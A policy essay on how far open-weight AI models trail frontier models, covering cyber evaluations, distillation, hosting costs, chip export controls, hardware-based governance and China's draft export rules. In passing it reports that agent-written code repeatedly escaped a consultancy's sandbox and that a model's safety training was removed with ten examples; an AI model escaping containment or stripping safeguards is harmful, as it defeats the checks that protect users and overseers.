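*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first set had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest were within reach of a technically trained beginner, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before it.

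AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. The attack it describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI treats this evidence as weaker because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

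Together these results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautions that its tests do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Newer tests suggest that the lag has not shrunk since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

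A single lag figure can mislead because a model can trail the frontier by more in some capabilities than in others, as Kimi K3 shows. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. The joint government test still found it well behind on hacking, so Amodei could still have been roughly right about cyber.

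Closed models therefore seem to have their longest lead in an area that a leading state would be most nervous about sharing. Their lead may be similar in other areas. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Distillation

Most developers of open models have far less computing power than the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. One way to narrow the difference is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments that made those answers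 good.

The compute saved by distillation is hard to measure. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into other models, the compute needed to reach a given score fell several-fold on one set of science questions and by orders of magnitude on a set of maths problems. Epoch AI guesses that distillation across a broad range of abilities cuts compute several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80 per cent on a hard maths competition, while a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 73 and one about a twenty-fifth of the size scored 29.

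Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

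If the leading companies closed hosted access to their best models, open developers would lose this shortcut. A partial test is under way, as companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could grow from three to six months to as much as nine. But the US Department of Commerce has also tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much the defences contributed.

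Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be an early sign of the same effect. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Hosted models may refuse so many hacking requests that their outputs contain few good examples for another model to learn from.

Closing access would probably slow open developers without stopping them, because they also learn from published research and from people who change employers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although its developer had published only limited details. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. A few billion tokens can be enough to learn from, so a ban would have to be nearly complete to work, and such a ban would drive away many of the leading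 companies' paying customers.

The lag also depends on which developers keep releasing their weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Alibaba has moved the other way and offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through hosted access. One or two such decisions among the strongest open developers could change the lag more than any defence against copying.

### When a few months are worth a concession

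For everyday work, a state loses little by waiting for free models. Once a free model does a job well enough, a better one adds little, even if it scores many points higher. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to fifty times less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's revenue.

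A lead matters more when someone is working against the user, as in computer security. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser before users had received the update. The model used them to build working attacks on six versions, at about 1,000 dollars each. A government whose defenders have only open models is using the same tools as its attackers. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to closed systems to prepare before everyone gets similar abilities without the safeguards.

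Flaws that defenders find and repair in those months stay repaired after the next open release, so a few months' access could justify a lasting concession. The worked example in the bargaining section leaves this out, because its benefit ends when a substitute arrives. But much of the gain would also reach states that had promised nothing. If one government finds a flaw in Firefox, the repair protects everyone who updates the browser. Only checks on a state's own systems, such as its tax database or power grid software, would give it something that non-signers lack.

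The break-even wait in that example was a little over six months, so the cyber estimates of six to seven months fall on both sides of it. The example's figures are invented, though, and a state that expected little harm from cyberattacks could reasonably refuse the bargain even if the wait were longer.

If the frontier and the open models both advanced twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the frontier's lead on Epoch's index would be about 10 points instead of 5. A state that competes with others in defence or high-technology industry would give up more to stay at the frontier, and it would want continuing access because any single model would fall out of date sooner. A state that wants AI for schools and clinics could value frontier access less, because within months it would have more capability than it could use, for free.

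Progress may also speed up only for the leaders. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to help with their own research, and that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. A wider gap would lengthen the wait for a free equivalent and make an offer of frontier access more valuable, even if companies did not change what they published.

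### What companies keep back

Companies now restrict access to some of their strongest models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra widely but kept its most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers. It has since limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

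Most measurements of the lag leave out models that companies have withheld from the public. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Leading states may therefore have more to offer than the published figures suggest. A recipient would find it hard to judge how much more, since it could not test a withheld model before accepting restraint in exchange for it.

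### Monitored access in return for restraint

Vetted access is already a small bargain in which customers accept a company's conditions in return for a tool that others cannot have. A leading state could ask its companies to admit a recipient's cyber-defence agency on the same terms, and ask the recipient for restraint in exchange. No open model would match the tool for some months. The companies already check and monitor these customers, so a government would not have to build the system from scratch.

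The monitoring would cover only part of what a leading state wants to know. A provider's records show what a recipient does with the hosted model, but they don't cover a large training run in the recipient's own data centre, which inspectors would still have to visit. The leading state would also take some risk, because attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find flaws, and nobody can take back a list of flaws once a recipient has it. The recipient could also use the model's answers for distillation, although limits on volume would make this harder.

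A recipient would worry about what the provider learned. A government that used a hosted model to check its networks would have to send a foreign company its code and details of its defences, and the results would list its weaknesses. Even a strict contract might not reassure it, because the company's home government could demand the records. A downloaded model would avoid this problem.

The recipient state would also worry about losing access. The provider could raise its prices, replace the model with one that worked less well in the state's language, or withdraw it under orders from its own government. The provider might be most tempted to cut the state off during an international crisis, when the state most needed help with its defences.

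A recipient that lost hosted access could switch to a free open model a few months older, so it would lose its lead but keep most of its ability. This makes a hosted offer safer to accept. It also weakens the threat of withdrawal, since the leading state can take away only the difference between the two models. The fallback works only for a recipient with the computers and staff to run an open model.

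A recipient could protect itself further by insisting that its commitment to restraint end if it loses access. The leading state would then lose something by cutting off access, which should make its promise of access more credible. But if the leading state caught the recipient misusing the model, it would face a difficult choice, because ending access would also free the recipient from inspection.

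## Computing power and expertise that weights do not bring

The strongest open-weight models are now too big for any desktop machine, so a government that downloads one still has to find the hardware to run it.

### Fitting one model into one server

The French company Mistral first offered Mistral Large 4 through its own hosted service on 6 October 2026. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 29 October. Anyone may download the model, retrain it and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. A ministry that ran the model for its own staff would probably not need one, while a national computing centre that served local businesses might.

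The model has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). At one byte per parameter, a common format for running models, the weights take up 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The weights alone would fill 93 per cent of that.

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many specialised parts and runs only a few at a time. At each step it uses four of its 128 parts, plus a shared one, and only about 52 billion of its parameters. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because any part may be needed for the next word, so the server must keep them all loaded.

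The remaining 78 gigabytes have to hold the KV cache, the model's working record of every conversation in progress. That is probably too little for more than a few long conversations. The Belgian research institute imec ran into the same problem with Kimi K3, as it reports in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights left no room for the cache on a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory, so imec had to move to one with 2.3 terabytes.

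A government that wanted to serve many people with Mistral Large 4 would therefore need a server with newer, larger chips or the compressed version that Mistral supplies. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) says the model needs an eight-chip server with more than a terabyte of memory. The previous model, Large 3, had 675 billion parameters and fitted on eight H200s with about 450 gigabytes to spare. Compressing Large 4 to half a byte per parameter would reduce its weights to about 525 gigabytes, but Mistral warns in its notes on Large 3 that the smaller format can be less precise.

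Chinese dealers quote 1.88 million yuan, about 267,000 dollars, for a server with eight H200s, according to 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs two such servers. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which cost about 3.6 million dollars. imec ran K3 on eight, so the recommendation is presumably meant for serving many more users.

Electricity adds much less. A server of this kind draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so running it continuously for a year at an assumed 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about 13,000 dollars before cooling. If the server lasts four years, hardware and power together come to roughly 80,000 dollars a year, excluding staff, the building and a spare server.

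Renting avoids the purchase but costs more over time. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that rented half of an eight-chip server. The standard price for the four chips was 18.37 dollars an hour. At that rate, a full server would cost about 320,000 dollars a year, more than its purchase price.

### How many people one server can serve

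How much computing power an open model needs depends mostly on what people do with it. imec tested open models on 64 programming tasks using coding agents, programs that let a model work through a job by itself. GLM-5.2 handled 24 sessions at once on a server with eight B200 chips, the generation after the H200. Kimi K3 handled 16 on a larger server and took about 38 minutes over a typical task, roughly eight times as long as Anthropic's hosted coding tool. K3 solved 86 per cent of the tasks, against 62.5 per cent for both GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8, but imec cautions that K3's training data may have included some of the tasks.

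Agents use a lot of computing power because they resend the whole conversation at every step. In the consultancy's logs, 96 per cent of the text its agents sent was text the model had already read. Ordinary questions and answers strain a server much less. With 16 programmers working, imec's GLM-5.2 server generated about 170 tokens a second in total. NVIDIA's page of speed tests, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, lists 58,582 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 on the same number of B200s.

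If a million people each used a model to read a million tokens and write a million tokens a month, they would need about 386,000 written tokens a second, which seven servers could supply at the benchmark speed. At the Chinese price of about 57,000 dollars a chip, the servers' chips would cost about 3.2 million dollars. Demand peaks in working hours and no server runs at benchmark speed all day, so a government might need five times as many servers, with chips costing about 16 million dollars. Many governments could pay that for a national service, but far fewer could pay to give a million programmers an agent each.

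A government with few users pays more to run the free model than to rent it from Mistral. Mistral charges 0.70 dollars for a million tokens read and 2.10 for a million written, so the same monthly use through its hosted service costs 2.80 dollars a person. An H200 server costs 80,000 dollars a year, so renting from Mistral is cheaper for fewer than about 2,400 people.

The consultancy found much the same with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At the standard price, its rented server would have cost 441 dollars a day, compared with 184 to 223 dollars for the same work through DeepSeek's own service. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that sells data on computing prices, puts self-hosting on rented hardware at only 0.12 to 0.35 dollars per million tokens written, but this assumes the server is always busy. A small country's health ministry lacks the worldwide customers that DeepSeek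 has to fill its servers.

### Where the chips are

Most states have nowhere on their own territory to rent such a server. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres where companies rent out computing power to anyone who pays. They found such regions in only 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had regions with the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI mostly runs on. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with GPUs, and all other countries together had 52. About 160 of the United Nations' 193 members had no region with GPUs.

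Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries whose clouds have chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and the rest the "Compute Desert". The inequality is greater when measured by computing power instead of locations. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, which Gomes also cites, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about a tenth.

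The cloud count is two years old and leaves out machines that governments, universities and companies keep for their own use. A ministry in the Compute Desert can own a server, or rent one abroad if it accepts that its data will leave the country. The figures show that few states could run open models on a large scale without going through a foreign company, and that very few could train a model that rivals the frontier.

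### A month's use in India and Ethiopia

Most people will not run a model themselves, so their access depends on the price of using one. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest closed models, would cost 18 dollars for a million tokens read and a million written. That was about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. The table gives the cost of the same use at late-2026 list prices and keeps their income figures, so it shows the change in price alone.

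| Model | Weights | Price of the month's use | Share of monthly GDP per head, India | Share, Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early 2025 | Closed | $18.00 | 9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $24.00 | 12% | 23% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | $2.80 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.75 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Anthropic's newer model costs a third more than the 2025 one, while the open models cost a small fraction of either. DeepSeek doubles its price at peak hours, but even then it is under 1.5 per cent of Ethiopian income. The models in the table differ in ability, which Ornn allowed for by comparing eleven open and eight closed models on a common index. The cheapest suitable open model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model.

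These are prices for hosted access to open models, so poor countries gain from a release without owning chips. DeepSeek V4-Pro's licence lets any company with servers sell access to the model, and competition among these hosts keeps the price down. A recipient state that turns down the bargain can therefore still use open models cheaply on somebody else's computers. Mistral's licence for its own model limits such competition.

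But moderate use may no longer be a good measure. In 27 days the consultancy's agents read 388.5 billion tokens and produced 5,610 finished changes to its software, or about 69 million tokens a change. At the flat rate of its Claude subscriptions, each change cost about a dollar. A programmer who made one every working day would spend about 22 dollars a month, or 11 per cent of the Indian income figure and 21 per cent of the Ethiopian one. The consultancy estimated that each change would cost 1.15 to 4.90 dollars with DeepSeek, after allowing for more failures and for checks by Claude, so the cheapest model per token may not be the cheapest per job. For demanding work, the affordability gap that Dennis and colleagues described has not closed.

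### People who can make a model useful

The consultancy's test also shows how much work it takes to turn a server into a useful service. Its engineers already managed a large fleet of coding agents, yet they needed five attempts to get DeepSeek running stably. Their reviewers then kept finding ways for agent-written code to escape the restricted area where it was supposed to run. The firm never let DeepSeek write real code and used it only to read code and report faults. This is one firm's experience with one model, but a ministry without such engineers would not have found these flaws.

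Dennis and colleagues argue that a country needs skilled people to adapt applications to local needs, to help firms in other industries use them, and to advise its government. Most of these people train in rich countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. Many who train elsewhere leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Leading companies can pay top researchers more than a million dollars a year.

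These figures show that experts are scarce, but not that the shortage is what holds a country back. Dennis and colleagues also list poor broadband, unreliable electricity, costly devices and low digital literacy as obstacles, and they do not measure which matters most. A country may face all of these problems at once. More engineers would do little for a clinic with no power, though they could help a tax office where nobody can check the model's answers.

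Adapting a model to local use seems to depend more on people and data than on chips. Gomes reports that Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of a commercial model by retraining it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. So changing how a model behaves costs very little, but making it reliable on, say, land disputes in Amharic is harder because somebody has to collect the documents and judge the answers. The company Cohere's Aya project, one of the efforts that Dennis and colleagues describe, gathered training data in dozens of neglected languages and made it public.

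A leading state could offer training centres, research grants and jobs that give graduates a reason to stay. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have planned an innovation laboratory in Nairobi as part of a billion-dollar programme for Kenya. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme does similar work for nuclear science and would be a natural model for the expertise part of an access bargain.

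### What a supplier can hold back

Free weights make chips more useful, so a leading state that gives up control over models may gain from its control over compute. Sastry and colleagues, whom Gomes quotes, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse buyers, and both sides can count chips. The supply chain for frontier chips is also very narrow. Gomes describes it as essentially Nvidia in design and the Taiwanese company TSMC in production.

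The seller's control over a chip mostly ends at delivery, as Canada's did over the CIRUS reactor. The buyer can run the chip for years, and the seller's remaining influence comes from repairs and the supply of newer, better chips. A provider keeps control of the computing capacity it rents out and, as Dennis and colleagues point out, can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. The consultancy had rented its server at a cheaper rate that let the provider reclaim it at any time, and the provider did so within minutes of the last test.

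States could also build a shared pool of computing power, much as European governments built shared facilities for particle physics at CERN, and admit users by agreed criteria. Dennis and colleagues suggest considering a user's location and whether the work would benefit poorer countries, and a bargain could add restraint as a criterion. A pool run by many states would be harder for one of them to shut down in a dispute, so recipients should be more willing to rely on it.

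Leading states have so far offered little of this. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI technology. That would pay for about thirty of the H200 servers in the hosting calculation. Public computing schemes such as Europe's EuroHPC mostly serve rich countries.

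### The terms that exporters already set

The United States attaches conditions to chip exports through licences issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its closest approach to an access bargain was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped the computing power that sellers could ship to most countries. The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reports that businesses in those countries could exceed the cap by agreeing to security and human rights standards. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, buyers who accepted the safety and security terms were to get both the most advanced American models and the large groups of chips needed to train them.

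The industry fiercely opposed the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally cancelled it in November 2026. No recipient ever had to decide whether the offer was worth its terms, so the episode shows that the US government could design such a trade, but not whether states would have accepted it.

The terms for China have been more commercial. In August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, an arrangement that Gomes calls legally contested. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its own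 customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Apart from the bar on military use, the conditions do not limit what a buyer may train.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or some 94 servers of the kind in the hosting calculation.

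Exports of advanced AI chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department's new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach prohibited buyers. The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, unless a deal involves only approved companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States do not need a licence for the five countries but must report monthly. The department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

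The new rule also applies to chips that have already been sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts providing the restricted kind of access, its operator needs American authorisation. The seller must warn the buyer of this at the time of sale. Canada could do nothing comparable about CIRUS. However, such a condition is only as effective as the seller's ability to find out what the data centre does.

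The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. If a court ruled that BIS lacked this power, the US government could still block chip sales but would lose much of its say over who rents the chips.

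This system would suit an access bargain, since governments and companies already apply for licences, check their customers, file reports and seek places on approved lists. But its conditions serve the US rivalry with China. Washington asks Malaysia to keep its data centres from Chinese customers, and does not ask it to open its own training runs to inspection. An access bargain would add restraints to these conditions, and a recipient that already gives up Chinese business for its chips has less reason to accept a second set of terms for the same goods. Washington may therefore be using up its leverage on competition with China before it raises safety.

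### Conditions inside the chip

Export licences depend on paperwork and on the honesty of buyers. Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and building the conditions into the hardware that runs them. He wants to make openness safer, not to strengthen anyone's bargaining position, and argues that limits on open models would mostly hide their use.

The proposal draws on FlexHEG, the chip design behind Aarne and Petrie's series. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules. This processor can issue a signed statement, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model or the data. A group of states voting together could have the authority to set and update the rules.

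Gomes would start with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware, to stop unauthorised duplication. Each chip would regularly report that it still complied, and a chip that missed a report would lose some functions but not shut down. Operators at military or isolated sites could renew a chip's licence offline, by physical delivery.

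With check-ins of this kind, a leading state could sell a chip outright and still be able to limit its performance later. If a recipient stopped admitting inspectors, its data centres would run at reduced capacity from the next renewal. The chip would become a continuing offer, like fuel for the Tarapur power station but renewed much more often. Recipients would again face the risk of being cut off, which open weights had removed.

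Gomes takes that risk seriously, citing an observation by Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Vipra has warned that governments could use such controls to watch or stop computing they merely dislike. In reply, Gomes proposes that no government or company could restrict a chip alone, that every action would go into a public log, and that the rules would lapse unless members renewed them. Regional bodies such as the African Union would do the checking, and development banks would pay for pilot projects in health and farming. These safeguards would reassure recipients but weaken a leading state's leverage, since it would need other members' consent to carry out a threat.

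The technology for such controls is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Gomes reports that most existing secure computing relies on ordinary processors, which ran models about twelve times more slowly than GPUs on average in one set of tests. Older chips without controls would also stay in use for years. Gomes responds to this objection that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also worked by tightening the rules on new production while old equipment wore out.

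That answer holds better for training models than for running them. A state needs many thousands of recent chips to train a frontier model, so controls on new chips would matter within a few years. But one old server is enough to run Mistral Large 4 for a small office, and Gomes's rule about registered copies cannot restrict a published file on an uncontrolled machine. Conditions in hardware would give a leading state some control over what recipients build next but very little over how they use models they have already downloaded.

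### Ways around the chip supplier

A recipient that dislikes the terms can look for another seller. Huawei already makes AI chips in China, and the nuclear buyers Gheorghe studied did best when suppliers competed. The November 2026 rule is meant to keep new competitors small by requiring licences for factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved. Designers based outside a group of mostly allied countries cannot use one of the two routes to approval, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some companies in Israel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chipmaking will eventually become too dispersed for hardware controls. The controls may hasten this, because a rival could advertise a chip without them.

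Buyers can also get chips through smugglers. The US Department of Justice dismantled a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the H200's list price, that would be nearly 6,000 chips, enough for several hundred servers like the one above.

Running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of running a leading model has risen. Открытые системы's *Стоимость развертывания LLM за год выросла почти втрое* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian firm MWS Cloud that the minimum set of Nvidia chips for one leading model cost 2.8 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The models had grown, and chip prices in Russia are a poor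 guide to prices elsewhere. Still, a state needs less from a chip supplier every year to get what last year's models could do, but more to run the best open model.

Small models reduce the need for computing power further. Starry Hope's *When to Use Ollama Cloud vs Local AI in 2026* (2026) lists several that fit on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, including a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. A school could use one without anyone's permission. But small models do much worse on hard work. In imec's test, a model small enough for a single chip solved about a third of the 64 programming tasks, while the hosted frontier model solved 40.

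Training people has a different weakness. A supplier can set conditions before a course starts, but it cannot take back what an engineer has learned if the engineer's government later breaks the agreement. Similarly, a recipient that trains a model on borrowed chips keeps the weights even if the provider stops lending. A leading state could offer places one year at a time, or lend chips for running models before it lends them for training, so it always has something left to withhold. It would also have to accept, as in Hymans's account of Yugoslavia, that some of the people it trains will never work for the government that signed.

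## What governments have done about releasing and withholding models

Governments have had since early 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, to react to freely released models. A government that thought each release weakened its bargaining position would have tried to stop releases, or at least to decide which ones to allow. For more than a year, the two leading states did the opposite. China partly changed course in 2026, and its draft rules are the clearest sign so far of which AI assets a government thinks it can still control.

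### Encouragement from both capitals

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House left each developer to decide whether to publish a model, but told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. The reason was partly strategic, since open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and the administration wanted those models to be American.

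The same plan proposed exporting packages of American chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. A foreign government could download an American open model without joining, but the United States wanted its partners to follow its export controls in return for the chips. It did not ask them to limit their own training runs or admit inspectors.

China promoted open models even more strongly. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also published in July 2025, supported open-source development, and the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that month. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. Jamestown Foundation's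 *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as a hedge against American bans on exporting computing power.

Both governments saw releases as a way to gain influence abroad. Neither seems to have worried about losing leverage over recipients, perhaps because neither was asking them for restraint. Their early enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence about whether a release ruins a bargain that trades access for restraint.

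Attitudes changed as models got better at hacking. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. That month President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control. On 27 July Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule. Ten days earlier, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly.

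### Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft rules on 16 October 2026. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

China has kept its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export since 2001. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), recent additions have mostly been methods of processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production and can use other countries' dependence as leverage. The Ministry of Commerce called the new revision routine and said it targeted no country, as Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*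 (2026) reports.

China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue would ban exports of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned technologies include tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive kind.

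The thresholds for restricted models matter most for open weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three, any one of which is enough. An exporter would need a licence for a model's weights, source code or architecture if:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
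- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

If one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 12,700 chips three months. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as reaching the size threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but it could qualify in another way. The size threshold will cover more models as developers build larger ones. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

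The same newspaper report ties the thresholds to models trained on "important data", a broader class than core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal read the use of such data as a separate reason a model would need a licence, so a large enough model would need one even if it were trained entirely on harmless data. On their reading, the rule on important data has its own exceptions, including one for models with no more than 0.1 per cent of such data in their training material, if the developer also meets several safety conditions.

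Under the ranking threshold, a model that leads today will drop out of the top ten as others overtake it, and its developer could then export it freely unless it exceeded one of the fixed thresholds. The ministry also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to its answers to reporters, reprinted in full by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A ranking threshold protects a lead over competitors but is a poor measure of danger, because an old model that can break into a power station does not become safer when newer models can do it better.

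### One model, several routes abroad

Under the draft, the rules for a restricted model depend on how it reaches foreign users. According to Xinhua, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| Route | What the foreign user receives | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | The full model | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | The full model | Automatic licence |
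| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | The full model | Licence needed |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Answers only | Automatic licence available |
| Access through an app, website or software interface | Answers only | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | A reduced model | Outside the controls |

In the ministry's view, a Chinese company does not export its model by letting foreign customers send it questions, because they never get the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the company may still need a licence if it also hands over files or technical documents. A company that gives a customer the weights can be exporting even if it keeps all its intellectual property, because the customer can then run the model without the company's help.

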